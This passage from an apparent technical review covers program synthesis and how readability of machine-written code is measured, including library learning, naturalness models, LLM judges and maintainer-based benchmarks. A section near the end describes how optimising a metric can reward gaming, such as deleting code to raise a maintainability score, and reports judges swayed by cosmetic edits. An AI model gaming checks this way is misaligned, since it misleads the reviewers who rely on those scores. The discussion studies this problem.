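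Ranking programs by learned preference was a commercial success in spreadsheets. In 2015 Singh and Gulwani trained a ranking for FlashFill and tested it on more than 175 text-editing tasks from Excel's product team and help forums. The synthesiser needed an average of 1.48 examples per task, compared with 4.17 under an earlier hand-made ranking that favoured simpler programs.

That result measures how well the ranking predicts what the user intended, not how readable the programs are. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* describes two programs that fit the same example of shortening a name. Given "Yoshua Bengio", one returns "Y Bengio" and the other "s Bengio". A spreadsheet user can see that the second is wrong from the finished column, without reading any code. The learned ranking had to put a program of the first kind on top, regardless of how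 its code looked.

### Turning repeated code into a library

In all these methods, people supply the building blocks. Library learning lets the machine add its own, by finding fragments that recur in its solutions and turning each into a function. The test for a good fragment is again length. Grand and colleagues write it as a cost to minimise:

cost(new function) = size of the function + total size of all programs after rewriting them to use it

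The fragment `max(x - y, 0)` has five blocks. Defining it as a function `g` takes five blocks, and each use then takes three (`g`, `x` and `y`). Two uses take 10 blocks without the function and 11 with it. Three uses take 15 without it and 14 with it, so the function makes the code shorter once it is used three times. Programmers apply a similar rule of thumb when they decide whether to factor out repeated code, which is one reason to hope the resulting functions will look familiar.

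*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known system of this kind. It repeats three phases. First, it searches for programs that solve the given tasks. It then rewrites those programs in many equivalent ways to expose shared fragments, and adds to its library the fragments that shorten the whole collection most. Finally, it trains a neural network to guide the next search, partly on tasks it generates by running random programs from the library.

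The rewriting step matters because repeated ideas rarely appear as identical text. One early solution doubled each number in a list and another subtracted one from each, but both were long-winded and had no obvious code in common. After rewriting, both contained the function known as `map`, which applies an operation to every item. That example had about 10<sup>14</sup> possible rewritings, and Ellis and colleagues devised a compact way to store and search them.

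DreamCoder's program for sorting a list of numbers shows how a learned library can make code easier to read. DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list, then used it to build one that finds the largest element, and used that to build one that finds the *n*th largest. With this library, it could write a sorting program in five function calls that amounts to "take the *n*th largest number, for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on". The same program needs 32 calls when written with only the original building blocks. Ellis and colleagues call that version "cryptic" and estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it.

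DreamCoder also relearned concepts that people use in other fields. Ellis and colleagues gave it data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, and it learned 93% of them, developing vector sums and inner products in the process. It produced routines for polygons, circles and spirals when trained on line drawings.

The evidence that DreamCoder's libraries are interpretable is mostly that its creators looked at them and recognised the contents. Someone who does not already know what an inner product is might not recognise one. Grand and colleagues are more sceptical, writing that a reader needs expertise in the domain and knowledge of lambda calculus, the terse mathematical notation in which DreamCoder writes its programs. The system develops conventions, in a sense, because training pushes its neural network to settle on one simple form among many equivalent ones. These conventions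 match human ones only when the shortest code is also the customary code.

### What names added

DreamCoder's functions have no meaningful names, but LILO, a system built by Grand and colleagues, names the functions it creates. It looks for solutions with both a language model and a conventional search. A fast compression program called Stitch then extracts the repeated fragments, and a language model gives each one a name and a short description based on examples of its use.

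In text-editing tasks, for example, Stitch extracted a pattern matching "a", "e", "i", "o" or "u" and labelled it `fn_42`. The language model renamed it `vowel_regex`. Because the model names functions in sequence, it could draw on that name when choosing later ones, such as `replace_consonant_with_substring` for a function that replaces consonants.

Grand and colleagues added this step because OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, had solved fewer tasks with a library of Stitch's unnamed, numbered functions than with no library. The table gives the average share of test tasks solved over three runs, before the conventional search begins.

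| Tasks | Model without a library | With numbered functions | With named functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 76.1% | 53.2% | 62.9% |
| Reasoning about scenes | 88.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
| Drawing | 32.1% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Naming the functions raised the score in text editing by 9.7 percentage points, less than half of the drop caused by the numbered functions. Names raised the score in scene reasoning by 2.3 points, much less than the variation between runs, and did not raise it in drawing. With the conventional search switched on, the complete system scored highest on all three kinds of task. Its lead was clearest in drawing, where it scored 49%, compared with 38% for the language model and search without a library.

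Grand and colleagues suspect that rewriting examples with names like `fn_42` worked like deliberate obfuscation, since language models infer what code does partly from its words. Avidan and Feitelson found a similar effect in human readers when they replaced variable names with letters. The number of tasks a model solves doesn't measure how much the names would help a person.

Some of the names were poor. Two functions that draw polygons got names that described the loop of moves and turns inside them but didn't mention polygons. The descriptions were sometimes false. For example, a length that stayed constant was described as doubling. Errors also spread, because each description drew on earlier ones. Grand and colleagues blame such mistakes for the lack of improvement in drawing. McDermott's warning about programs with impressive labels applies here because a machine attaches the labels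 and the next round of the search relies on them.

### Measuring how predictable code is

A size penalty approximates people's coding habits badly, and hand-set weights approximate them only for the blocks somebody thought to adjust. Another approach is to measure those habits from code people have written. Hindle and colleagues laid the groundwork for this in *On the Naturalness of Software*, first published in 2012. They conjectured that although programming languages allow endless variety, the programs people write are mostly simple and repetitive, like everyday speech.

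They tested this with a language model in the older, simpler sense, a table of probabilities for the next token (a word or symbol) given the few tokens before it. An *n*-gram model uses the previous *n* − 1 tokens. Cross-entropy measures how badly such a model predicts a text of *N* tokens:

H = −(1/*N*) × [log₂ p(token 1) + log₂ p(token 2) + … + log₂ p(token *N*)]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If four tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, they contribute 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, and the cross-entropy is the average, 7/4 = 1.75 bits. If the last token were an unusual name with probability 1/1,024, it would contribute 10 bits and the average would double to 3.5. A cross-entropy of 2 bits is equivalent to guessing among four equally likely tokens each time, and 8 bits to guessing among 256.

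Hindle and colleagues trained language models on nine-tenths of a body of text and measured how well they predicted the rest, in bits per token, where a lower number means more predictable text. English started at about 10 bits when the model ignored context and levelled off a little under 8 as it used more. Ten Java projects also became more predictable with context, and some fell below 2 bits. Punctuation and keywords account for part of the gap between Java and English, and later researchers who removed them found code less repetitive than these figures suggest.

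To check whether the models had merely learned Java's grammar, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project and tested it on the other nine. Cross-entropy was always lower on the project's own code, so each project has regularities that Java doesn't impose and other projects don't share. This is the more important result for conventions, because such regularities are roughly what a team means by its own way of doing things. Programs with similar purposes also resembled one another. Across ten categories of Linux software, cross-entropy was 3 to 4.5 bits within a category and typically 5 to 5.5 bits between categories.

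### Naturalize: learning a project's habits

Allamanis and colleagues used this measure to build Naturalize, a tool for unwritten conventions. It reads a project's existing code and suggests changes to names and layout that would make new code more like the rest. It would check the parameter `res`, which a reviewer objected to in the Microsoft class, roughly as follows.

1. *Find every use.* It collects all the places where `res` refers to the same thing, so that a renaming changes them together.
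2. *Propose alternatives.* It looks elsewhere in the project for the same surrounding tokens with a different name in the middle, and finds candidates such as `results` and `queryResults`.
3. *Score each version.* It substitutes each candidate and computes the cross-entropy of the code with the sign reversed, so that a higher score means more typical of the project. This does not simply reward common names. Although `i` is common everywhere, `QueryResults i` is rare.
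4. *Compare with the original.* It subtracts the original's score from the candidate's. Suppose the code has 12 tokens and the version with `queryResults` is 64 times as probable. Since 64 is 2<sup>6</sup>, the gap is 6/12, or 0.5 bits per token.
5. *Suggest a change, or nothing.* It shows a short list of candidates whose gap exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 the programmer would see `queryResults`, and with 0.6 there would be no suggestion. If the original name scores best, the tool also stays silent.

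A tool that rewards typical code could replace every unusual name with a common one. Allamanis and colleagues avoid much of this in their tool, Naturalize, by replacing all rare names in the training code with a single placeholder token. If the placeholder scores best at some point in the code, the model predicts that a rare name belongs there, and Naturalize keeps the existing name. At reasonable thresholds, it still suggested replacing about 20% of rare names with common ones.

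Naturalize was tested at scale on names that programmers had chosen in ten popular Java projects, to see whether it would suggest the same names after learning only from each project's other files. When it was free to decline to make a suggestion in half of the cases, 94% of its suggestions matched the original names. For layout, the figure was 98%. These are good results for a tool that needs no written rules, but the test assumes that the original programmer's choice was right.

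In a harder test, Allamanis and colleagues checked whether Naturalize could catch violations. They changed one name or one piece of spacing in some methods and left others alone. With the threshold set to reject at most 5% of the unchanged methods, Naturalize rejected 40% of the changed ones. A team could use such a filter to reduce style comments in review, though it would still miss most violations.

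They also sent 18 patches based on its suggestions to five well-known open-source projects, and the maintainers accepted 14. One project ignored its patches. The developers of JUnit, a testing tool, rejected a proposal to rename a variable from `e` to `t`, saying "we should consistently use e". When Allamanis and colleagues showed them the places in JUnit where the code already used `t`, the developers changed those to `e`.

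The suggestion was wrong but still useful, because it exposed an inconsistency that nobody had noticed. It also shows the limit of the method. Frequency in a codebase is evidence of a convention, but its maintainers decide what the convention is. The score also can't detect when a name is typical of a project but false about the code, like the `searchChars` parameter that misled developers in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment.

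### JSNice and Bayou: human names and human structure

Naturalize needs code that is already mostly sensible, but JSNice, which ETH Zurich's SRI Lab introduced in 2015, works on code with almost no meaningful names. Websites usually send JavaScript to the browser in "minified" form, with variable names shortened to single letters to save space. JSNice tries to restore meaningful names, which makes it a fair test of whether a machine could name the variables in a synthesised program.

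It separates names that it must keep, such as those belonging to the browser, from names that it may change, and records how the two kinds relate. In `b.open('GET', a, false)`, for instance, `b` has an `open` operation, and `a` is the second input to `open`. From more than 10,000 GitHub projects, it has learned a score for each pair of names related in such a way. Because the best name for one variable depends on the names of its neighbours, it chooses all the new names together, looking for the combination with the highest total score. In this example, it changes `b` to `req`, short for "request", and `a` to `fileUrl`.

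JSNice recovered 63.4% of names in minified code exactly. Leaving the code untouched would have scored 25.3%, because minifiers keep some names, so the gain was about 38 percentage points. But exact matching counts `request` as a failure if the programmer wrote `req`. Choosing each name separately lowered accuracy about as much as discarding 90% of the training data.

JSNice kept the name `f` for the function containing that line, because it doesn't change names that code elsewhere may depend on. If a synthesiser produced the one-line `f` for library fines, a tool like JSNice could find a better name for `a`, but it would not rename the function. It also wouldn't split the 75 into three days at 25 cents, because it changes only names.

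Murali and colleagues took the opposite approach with Bayou, which learns structure from human code and ignores variable names. They extracted 150,000 methods from about 1,500 Android apps and automatically reduced each to a sketch. A sketch keeps the loops, conditions, error handling, order of library calls and data types, but drops variable names and other details. A neural network learns which sketches go with which hints, such as the name of a library call. A conventional search then fills in the details, following the language's type rules.

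Given only the hint `readLine`, Bayou produced a method that opens a file, reads it line by line, closes it, and handles possible errors. It included the last two steps, although the hint did not specify them, because programmers who read files usually include them. Following convention here made the program safer as well as more familiar.

Murali and colleagues measured how often the programmer's own method appeared among Bayou's first ten answers, ignoring variable names. With all the available hints, it appeared for 59% of the test methods, compared with 13% for the same kind of network trained on full programs. They trained two networks on full programs, and about 3% of the programs these produced were ungrammatical. With half the hints, and on combinations of hints and structure absent from the training data, the figure was 23% for Bayou and 2% for the network trained on full programs.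 A network could therefore learn how people structure code once it no longer had to learn names and details at the same time, but Bayou's output still lacked meaningful variable names.

### Programs that language models evolve

Researchers revived genetic programming in a new form once language models could propose the changes. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented FunSearch. A person writes the outline of a program, and a language model repeatedly rewrites one function inside it. An automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become examples for the next round. Chaudhuri describes FunSearch as using language models to direct an evolutionary search, and notes that it found examples that prove mathematical statements. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve extended the approach from single functions to much larger programs.

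In these systems, a model trained on human code writes the mutations, so they have ordinary names, comments and idioms, which random crossover could never supply. The selection step, however, has not changed. If the evaluator scores only performance, a useless line is not penalized, and an outdated comment survives as long as the code beneath it performs well.

The developers of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both present readable output as an advantage. The FunSearch team noticed symmetries in the code of some high-scoring programs and used them to narrow the problem, which led to better solutions. Google adopted an AlphaEvolve program for scheduling jobs in its data centres, and the developers said they preferred it to a neural network partly because it was easier to interpret and debug. People did learn from or work with evolved code in these cases, but the evidence is the developers' own accounts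 of successful programs, and a neural network is a low standard for readability.

A stricter comparison would match evolved programs with human-written ones that perform equally well, and ask outside programmers to explain or repair both. Researchers seldom take even the simpler step of measuring more than one quality of the code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to make model-written code more readable, efficient or secure, and found that only 70 measured any of these qualities other than the one they were trying to improve.

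## How can readability and adherence to conventions be measured?

The most direct way to find out whether code is readable is to watch people read it, but doing so for every new function is impractical. Researchers and toolmakers therefore use automated substitutes: formulas that count features of the code, models trained on people's ratings, and language models used as judges. These substitutes are useful only to the extent that they agree with people, and that agreement is often weak.

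### Four formulas, worked on one function

This function adds up a borrower's fines, using the constants from the library example:

```python
def total_fine_cents(all_days_late):
    total = 0
    for days_late in all_days_late:
        if days_late > GRACE_DAYS:
            fine = (days_late - GRACE_DAYS) * CENTS_PER_DAY
            if fine > MAX_FINE_CENTS:
                fine = MAX_FINE_CENTS
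            total = total + fine
    return total
```

*Cyclomatic complexity*, a measure from 1976, starts at 1 and adds 1 for each loop or condition, so code with one loop and two conditions scores 4. The score is the same whether these are nested or come one after another.

*Cognitive complexity* takes nesting into account. The software company SonarSource introduced it in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. As *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) explains, each break in the straight-line flow adds 1, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it. The loop here adds 1, the outer condition 2 and the inner condition 3, for a total of 6. Without nesting, the total would be 3.

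The *Maintainability Index* combines branching with length and with Halstead volume, a measure of how much there is to take in. The volume is the number of operators and operands, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. Tools disagree about what to count. If keywords count as operators, and the first line and punctuation don't count, this function has 31 operators and operands, of which 16 are distinct. Its volume is 31 × 4 = 124. A common version of the index, in which 100 is best, is:

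MI = (100/171) × [171 − 5.2 ln(volume) − 0.23 × (cyclomatic complexity) − 16.2 ln(lines)]

With nine lines, that gives a score of (100/171) × (171 − 25.1 − 0.9 − 35.6) = 64. Length affects the score far more than branching does. Doubling the number of lines lowers the score by 6.6 points, while an extra condition lowers it by about 0.13.

*Issues per thousand lines* is the number of rule violations that a static analyser reports for every thousand lines of code. If a linter reports that the function has no description and that `min` could replace the inner condition, that is two issues in nine lines, or 222 per thousand. Adding nine unnecessary lines that break no rules would halve the rate.

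The first three formulas give these results for the new function and for the two earlier versions of the library fine, leaving out descriptions and the constants defined above the function:

| Function | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity | Maintainability Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total_fine_cents` | 4 | 6 | 64 |
| `late_fine_cents` | 1 | 0 | 78 |
| `f` | 1 | 0 | 83 |

The cryptic one-liner `f` scores the same as the conventional version on both complexity measures and better on the index because it is shorter. None of these formulas depends on what a name means or where the number 75 came from.

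### How closely the formulas track people

Muñoz Barón and colleagues gathered data from ten earlier experiments, with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code, and measured how the data correlated with the code's cognitive complexity. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Complexity correlated at 0.54 with the time people needed, at −0.29 with their ratings of how understandable the code was, and at only −0.13 with the correctness of their answers.

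Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people made up for harder code by spending longer on it. If so, cognitive complexity would be a fair guide to effort but would poorly predict mistakes, which matter more in a safety review. Correlations between cognitive complexity and time ranged from −0.03 to 0.94 across experiments. In nine of the ten data sets, the median piece of code had a cognitive complexity of 4 or less, so the evidence mostly concerns simple code.

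Length may explain part of the correlation with time, since longer functions tend to have more branches and also take longer to read. According to Kadam, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) examined 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions and found that complexity metrics did little to distinguish the two groups after controlling for size. The human functions were roughly twice as long, so a raw comparison of complexity would mostly have reflected length.

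Analysers have a different weakness in that people often don't care about what they report. In *Code readability assessment and improvement* by Dantas and Maia, two evaluators identified 77 rules in the linter SonarLint that concern readability. The paper also cites earlier findings that developers leave many analyser warnings unfixed, and that analysers miss some of the readability improvements developers make.

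The choice of formula can even reverse a comparison. *SWE-CI* (2026) compared code from 20 language models with human solutions to the same problems. Most models scored better than the humans on Pylint, a Python linter, but all scored worse on the Maintainability Index. *SWE-CI* concludes that the models' code is clean on the surface but inherently complex. This conclusion assumes that the index measures deeper quality, even though it ranks `f` first.

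A more demanding test of a formula is whether it predicts trouble when somebody changes the code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) takes two solutions to the same task, one by a person and one by a coding agent, and has an agent make the same further change to both. When the change succeeded on only one version, the usual maintainability metrics generally did not explain the difference. However, an agent made these changes, and people may struggle with different things.

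### Models trained on human ratings

Researchers can fit a formula to people's opinions instead of choosing one in advance. People rate pieces of code, and the researchers then take a set of measurements of each piece and find the weights on them that best reproduce the average ratings. The fitted formula can then be used to score code that nobody has rated.

Buse and Weimer's 2010 model is the classic example of a readability measure. About 120 students rated 100 Java fragments, each only three simple statements long, from 1 to 5, and the model predicts their ratings from surface features such as line length. In 2018 Scalabrino and colleagues published a model that also uses vocabulary features, such as whether the comments and names use the same words. Their data set has 200 complete methods, each rated by nine students.

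*Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) tested several such models against six sets of human ratings covering 1,100 pieces of code. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when a model puts the code in the same order as people do. The table shows the averages and the results for three of the six sets. The simple model by Posnett and colleagues is based on the code's size and how varied its symbols are.

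| Method | Buse and Weimer's ratings | Scalabrino's ratings | JetBrains' ratings | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting statements | −0.14 | −0.36 | −0.28 | −0.36 |
| Posnett's model | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Scalabrino's model | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol as judge | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Wang and Barr's model | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The older models do well on the fragments that Buse and Weimer used and much worse on the ratings from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Size again matters a lot. On a fourth set, of whole Java classes, counting statements alone reached −0.57, nearly as strong as the 0.61 of Posnett's model.

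Wang and Barr's own model has 11 features. Five of them measure how surprising parts of the code are to a language model, much as Naturalize did, but separately for names, constants and assigned values. The averages overstate its lead, because one of the six sets has only 17 programs, which Wang and Barr used while developing the model. Without that set, its average is 0.59, against 0.53 for Posnett's. Wang and Barr also chose the features using all six sets.

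One of their examples closely resembles `f`. It is a well-known compact function that finds the day of the week using a table of month offsets hidden inside a piece of text. Five developers all gave it the lowest possible rating, yet four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles. A model that has learned to rate short code highly can therefore badly overrate code that is short because it is clever.

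Machine-written code also differs from the code these models were trained on. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human Centered Approach* (2024), 390 programmers assessed 120 pieces of AI-generated Java. The existing models' scores generally matched these assessments poorly, and only Scalabrino's model correlated moderately with them.

People disagree about readability, so no model can match all of their ratings. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* notes that in earlier studies an individual's ratings correlated at only about 0.5 with the group average. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with that average may therefore predict it about as well as a typical rater does. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of the human evaluations in existing data are self-contradictory. Agreement seems to be higher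 among people with similar backgrounds. The ten Java developers in *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), who had similar experience, agreed fairly well. For a team that wants code it can read itself, ratings from its own members may be more useful than a larger set from outsiders.

### Language models as judges

Language models can rate code readability without being trained on human ratings. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on 656 pieces of code that people had already rated. The prompts listed criteria such as naming, structure and comments, and asked for a score from 0 to 20 with a short reason. The language models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, while Scalabrino's much simpler model reached 0.31 for Java. The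 language models were also more lenient than people, rating 65% of the code as readable compared with 44%.

The Python figure may understate the judges' ability, because people called fewer than 2% of the Python examples unreadable, and a ranking is hard to match when nearly all the examples fall in the middle or above. The models are also old. They include GPT-4o and six small models that can run locally.

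GPT-6.1 Sol, which Wang and Barr tested with a prompt from the same study, did better. It reached 0.49 on Scalabrino's ratings and 0.60 on those from JetBrains, but only 0.21 on Buse and Weimer's fragments. People rated one of these fragments 2.6 out of 5 on average, near the bottom of the set. GPT-6.1 Sol made comments on it that would have helped a reviewer, pointing out an uninformative name, unexplained numbers and true-or-false values, and a long final line, but then gave it a misleading score of 18 out of 20.

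Judges are much better at detecting deliberate damage. Wang and Barr took 200 classes from respected open-source projects and made each worse in 13 ways, for example by shortening names, removing comments or squeezing the layout. GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its score for 96% of the damaged Java versions and 93% of the Python ones. Scalabrino's model did so for 61% of the Java versions, and for only 24% of those with damaged names. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), all nine judges reacted to missing comments and obscure names. But distinguishing good code from deliberately damaged code is easier than ranking two ordinary solutions, which is what a judge usually has to do.

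Kadam describes experiments by Moon and colleagues in which every judge they tested changed its scores after superficial edits, such as renamed variables or added comments, even when the judge had to write tests first. Good names make code more readable, but renaming a variable can't make a program more correct, so a judge that gives a single score for overall quality may be counting good names as evidence that the code works. Kadam also lists biases towards longer answers, a judge's own output and answers in a particular position. A careful evaluation would therefore have the judge score readability separately, use tests to check correctness, and present the candidates in both orders.

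### Obedience, habit and resemblance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks of code style measure at least three different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an evaluator who asks a model to write the library function could add "keep every line under 60 characters" and check whether the code complies. The evaluator could instead leave style out of the request and see what style the model uses by default, or compare the answer with the version that the library's own programmer wrote.

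Most benchmarks presented as tests of code quality measure how well a model follows instructions. RACE puts each requirement, such as readability, in the prompt and scores whether the model meets it. NoFunEval names the desired quality in an instruction to edit code. Newer benchmarks use instructions that are easier to check. SWE-IF has 30 verifiable instructions, and CIFE has 1,000 tasks with constraints in 13 categories. Results from all these benchmarks are useful to a team that has written down its rules and gives them to the model, but they are little help in judging whether code follows the unwritten habits that Allamanis and colleagues called mores.

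Researchers often measure readability and adherence to conventions by running an analyser or a judge over the answers to an ordinary correctness test, so any weakness in the analyser or judge affects the result. *SWE-CI* instead infers maintainability from whether the software keeps working through a series of changes. This requires no formula for style, but a failure could come from a hard task as easily as from unreadable code.

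Resemblance scores usually count the short sequences of symbols that an answer shares with a reference solution. The best known, BLEU, comes from machine translation. If someone changed the minus sign in `late_fine_cents` to a plus, the function would charge for books returned on time and still match the reference almost perfectly. `total_fine_cents` applies the same policy correctly with nested conditions, but shares much less text with the reference.

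Researchers have found the same weakness in practice. *CodeJudge* (2024) compared such scores with the true quality of the code on four benchmarks. BLEU's rank correlation with quality was between 0.37 and 0.49 on two benchmarks but below 0.1 on the other two. CodeBLEU, a variant designed for programs, ranged from 0.16 to 0.44. Zhuo's *ICE-Score* also reports that scores based on matching symbols correlate weakly with practitioners' opinions.

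NoFunEval scores maintainability edits on both rule-following and similarity to a reference. It runs a static analyser and weights the result by how closely the model's edit matches a reference edit. A model that improves the code in a different but equally good way therefore gets a lower score. Measuring similarity makes more sense when the reference is a team's existing code and the question is whether new code fits in, as with Naturalize.

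### Would a maintainer merge it?

When project maintainers decide whether to accept a change, they judge all these qualities together. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects. The maintainers either accepted each change or gave their main reason for refusing it: it didn't work, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. METR estimated that maintainers would refuse about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

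Human reviews are slow and must be repeated for each new model. FrontierCode is an attempt to record maintainers' standards once and apply them automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria for accepting a solution. The model gets the project's guidelines on testing and style, along with a short description of the task.

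| Question | How FrontierCode answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Runs hidden tests; on open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to details such as the solution's function names |
| Does it break anything or fail the project's style checks? | Runs the project's own commands |
| Do the agent's new tests check the right thing? | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
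| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits the files and lines it may touch, sometimes with a language model's check |
| Does it follow the project's conventions and read well? | Asks a language model to score it against the maintainer's written criterion |

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning that failing it would stop a maintainer from merging the change, or a non-blocker, which only affects the change's quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. If the weights add up to 100, a solution that meets every blocker but fails style criteria with a total weight of 30 scores 70%, while one that fails a single blocker with a weight of 5 scores zero.

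One task shows why some conventions are blockers. The model must write a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the helper and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, so no test of current behaviour can find the fault. But if someone later changed the helper to write to a file, most of each long warning would still go to the error output, so a maintainer would refuse the model's code.

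To check the criteria, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a good solution that differs from the expected one to see whether it fails. The author must also produce four solutions whose scores range from 0 to 100%. Lu and colleagues, who developed FrontierCode, report 81% fewer false positives, meaning bad solutions that pass, than on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check the criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that still combines hidden tests with criteria from maintainers.

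A language model still decides whether code follows a project's conventions. Its task is easier than that of the judges Ouédraogo and colleagues tested, because it answers a narrow question written by someone who knows the project instead of rating readability in general. A direct test of the whole method would compare FrontierCode's decisions with those of maintainers who reviewed the same solutions but didn't write the criteria.

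### Why the tool that improves code cannot also judge it

An automatic process revising `total_fine_cents` to raise its Maintainability Index could replace everything after the first line with `return 0`. This raises the score from 64 to 91 and lowers cognitive complexity from 6 to 0. Deleting more raises the index further. Kadam lists a documented case in which deleting code produced a perfect maintainability score, along with fixes that passed a security analyser but did not satisfy the people who reviewed them.

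Running the tests would catch the empty function, because borrowers would no longer owe anything. But choosing versions by linter score can mislead even if every version works and no model tries to cheat. If people find 16 versions of a function equally readable and their linter counts differ by chance, keeping the version with the fewest warnings improves the linter's score without making the code more readable. Any imperfect score reflects both real quality and error, so choosing the highest score also selects for errors that raise it. Only a measure with different errors can separate real quality from error.

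*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a tool that reports the cyclomatic complexity of newly changed functions to a coding agent while it works. Agents that received these reports wrote code in which functions with a complexity above 10 accounted for a smaller share of the total complexity. This is good evidence that agents act on the feedback, but much weaker evidence that people would find the code easier to maintain.

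A second measure doesn't help much if it shares the first one's errors. The Maintainability Index includes cyclomatic complexity and depends heavily on length, so it can't independently confirm that simplifying a function was worthwhile. Kadam recommends keeping at least one measure of each quality out of the improvement process, reporting scores separately for programs that work, and having people review a sample to validate the automatic measures. For the library function, a linter could guide the revisions, and tests could check that it still calculates fines correctly. Programmers who haven't seen the linter's report could then look for a planted fault in the old or the new version.

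## How closely does code from current models match human code?

Code from current models follows written conventions for names, spacing and other details that a linter can check about as well as human code does, and often better. It differs more from human code in structure. Models tend to add new logic to functions that are already long, and to repeat code that a programmer might move into a shared function. Both problems get worse when an agent keeps extending its own program. More capable models now write cleaner code than weaker ones, but most comparisons with human code used models that are no longer current.

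### Names, layout and other surface habits

*SWE-CI* contains 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. In each task, an agent starts with an old version of a project and must make it pass the tests for a later version, which people reached after an average of 233 days and 71 commits. On the tasks that models solved, code from 15 of the 20 models had better Pylint scores than the human version.

Dantas and Maia found something similar in Java. For 327 programming questions, they compared answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek with answers people had posted on Stack Overflow. SonarLint raised 1,458 readability warnings on 1,635 pieces of code, and the models' code frequently had fewer warnings than the human code.

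Models also name things differently from people. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' solutions to programming-contest problems with solutions people submitted before 2020. The models tended to use longer function names and snake case, which joins words with underscores. Most models avoided single-letter variables and names that end in a digit. In one example, a model rewrote a person's program and changed `ml` and `mlt` to `max_length` and `current_length`. Python's official style guide recommends snake case for functions and variables, so here the model followed convention more closely than the person did.

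Code can follow human conventions and still not look human. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* trained *n*-gram models, the tables of token probabilities that Hindle and colleagues used, on functions written by people and by several language models. The machine-written functions resembled one another in style but differed from the human ones. They were more repetitive, as if they came from a template.

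A model's code resembles a particular person's more closely when the model is given that person's code. Xu and colleagues measured overlap in vocabulary on a scale where identical code scores 1. When six models solved Python problems from the description alone, their code scored between 0.21 and 0.27 against a human solution. When they were given a working human solution to revise, the scores rose to between 0.50 and 0.85. Part of that rise comes from lines the models left unchanged, which match perfectly. But most professional work is editing existing code, so the higher scores are probably closer to what a team would see.

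### Why comparisons of short programs disagree

Researchers who look beyond surface style get conflicting results. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) uses the analyser SonarQube to compare Python solutions by people with those by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Kadam describes a Java comparison by Paul and colleagues, who counted code smells, which are patterns that work but suggest a design problem. The table lists both studies with the other comparisons of short programs.

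| Comparison | Human code | Result for the models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Dantas and Maia | Stack Overflow answers in Java | Often fewer readability warnings |
| Paul and colleagues | Professional reference solutions in Java | More smells from all four models, with a wider gap on complex tasks |
| Santa Molison and colleagues | Solutions from programming-problem websites, in Python | Fewer bugs overall, but some new structural faults on the hardest problems |
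| Xu and colleagues | Contest solutions from before 2020 | More branching than human code in Python from all 11 models; less in C and C++ from all but one |
| *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* | Functions from open-source projects in Python, Java and C | About half the lines and half the branching |

The findings conflict partly because the studies compared models with different kinds of human code. Dantas and Maia reached the opposite conclusion from Paul and colleagues, though both groups studied Java. People post Stack Overflow answers to make a point quickly, while professionals wrote the reference solutions as examples of good work. Contest programmers write under time pressure and rarely look at their code again, so producing tidier code than theirs doesn't show that a model can match a careful team.

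The task also affects the comparison. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* had models write each function from a short description and its first line, without seeing the rest of the project. The human versions came from real projects, where functions gather special cases and error handling over the years. A model could not have known about most of these, so its shorter function may do less. The study relied on static analysis, which can't show whether two functions do the same job. One of the most typical faults in the models' code was an unused parameter, an input that the function accepts but ignores, which would fit with functions that left out part of the work.

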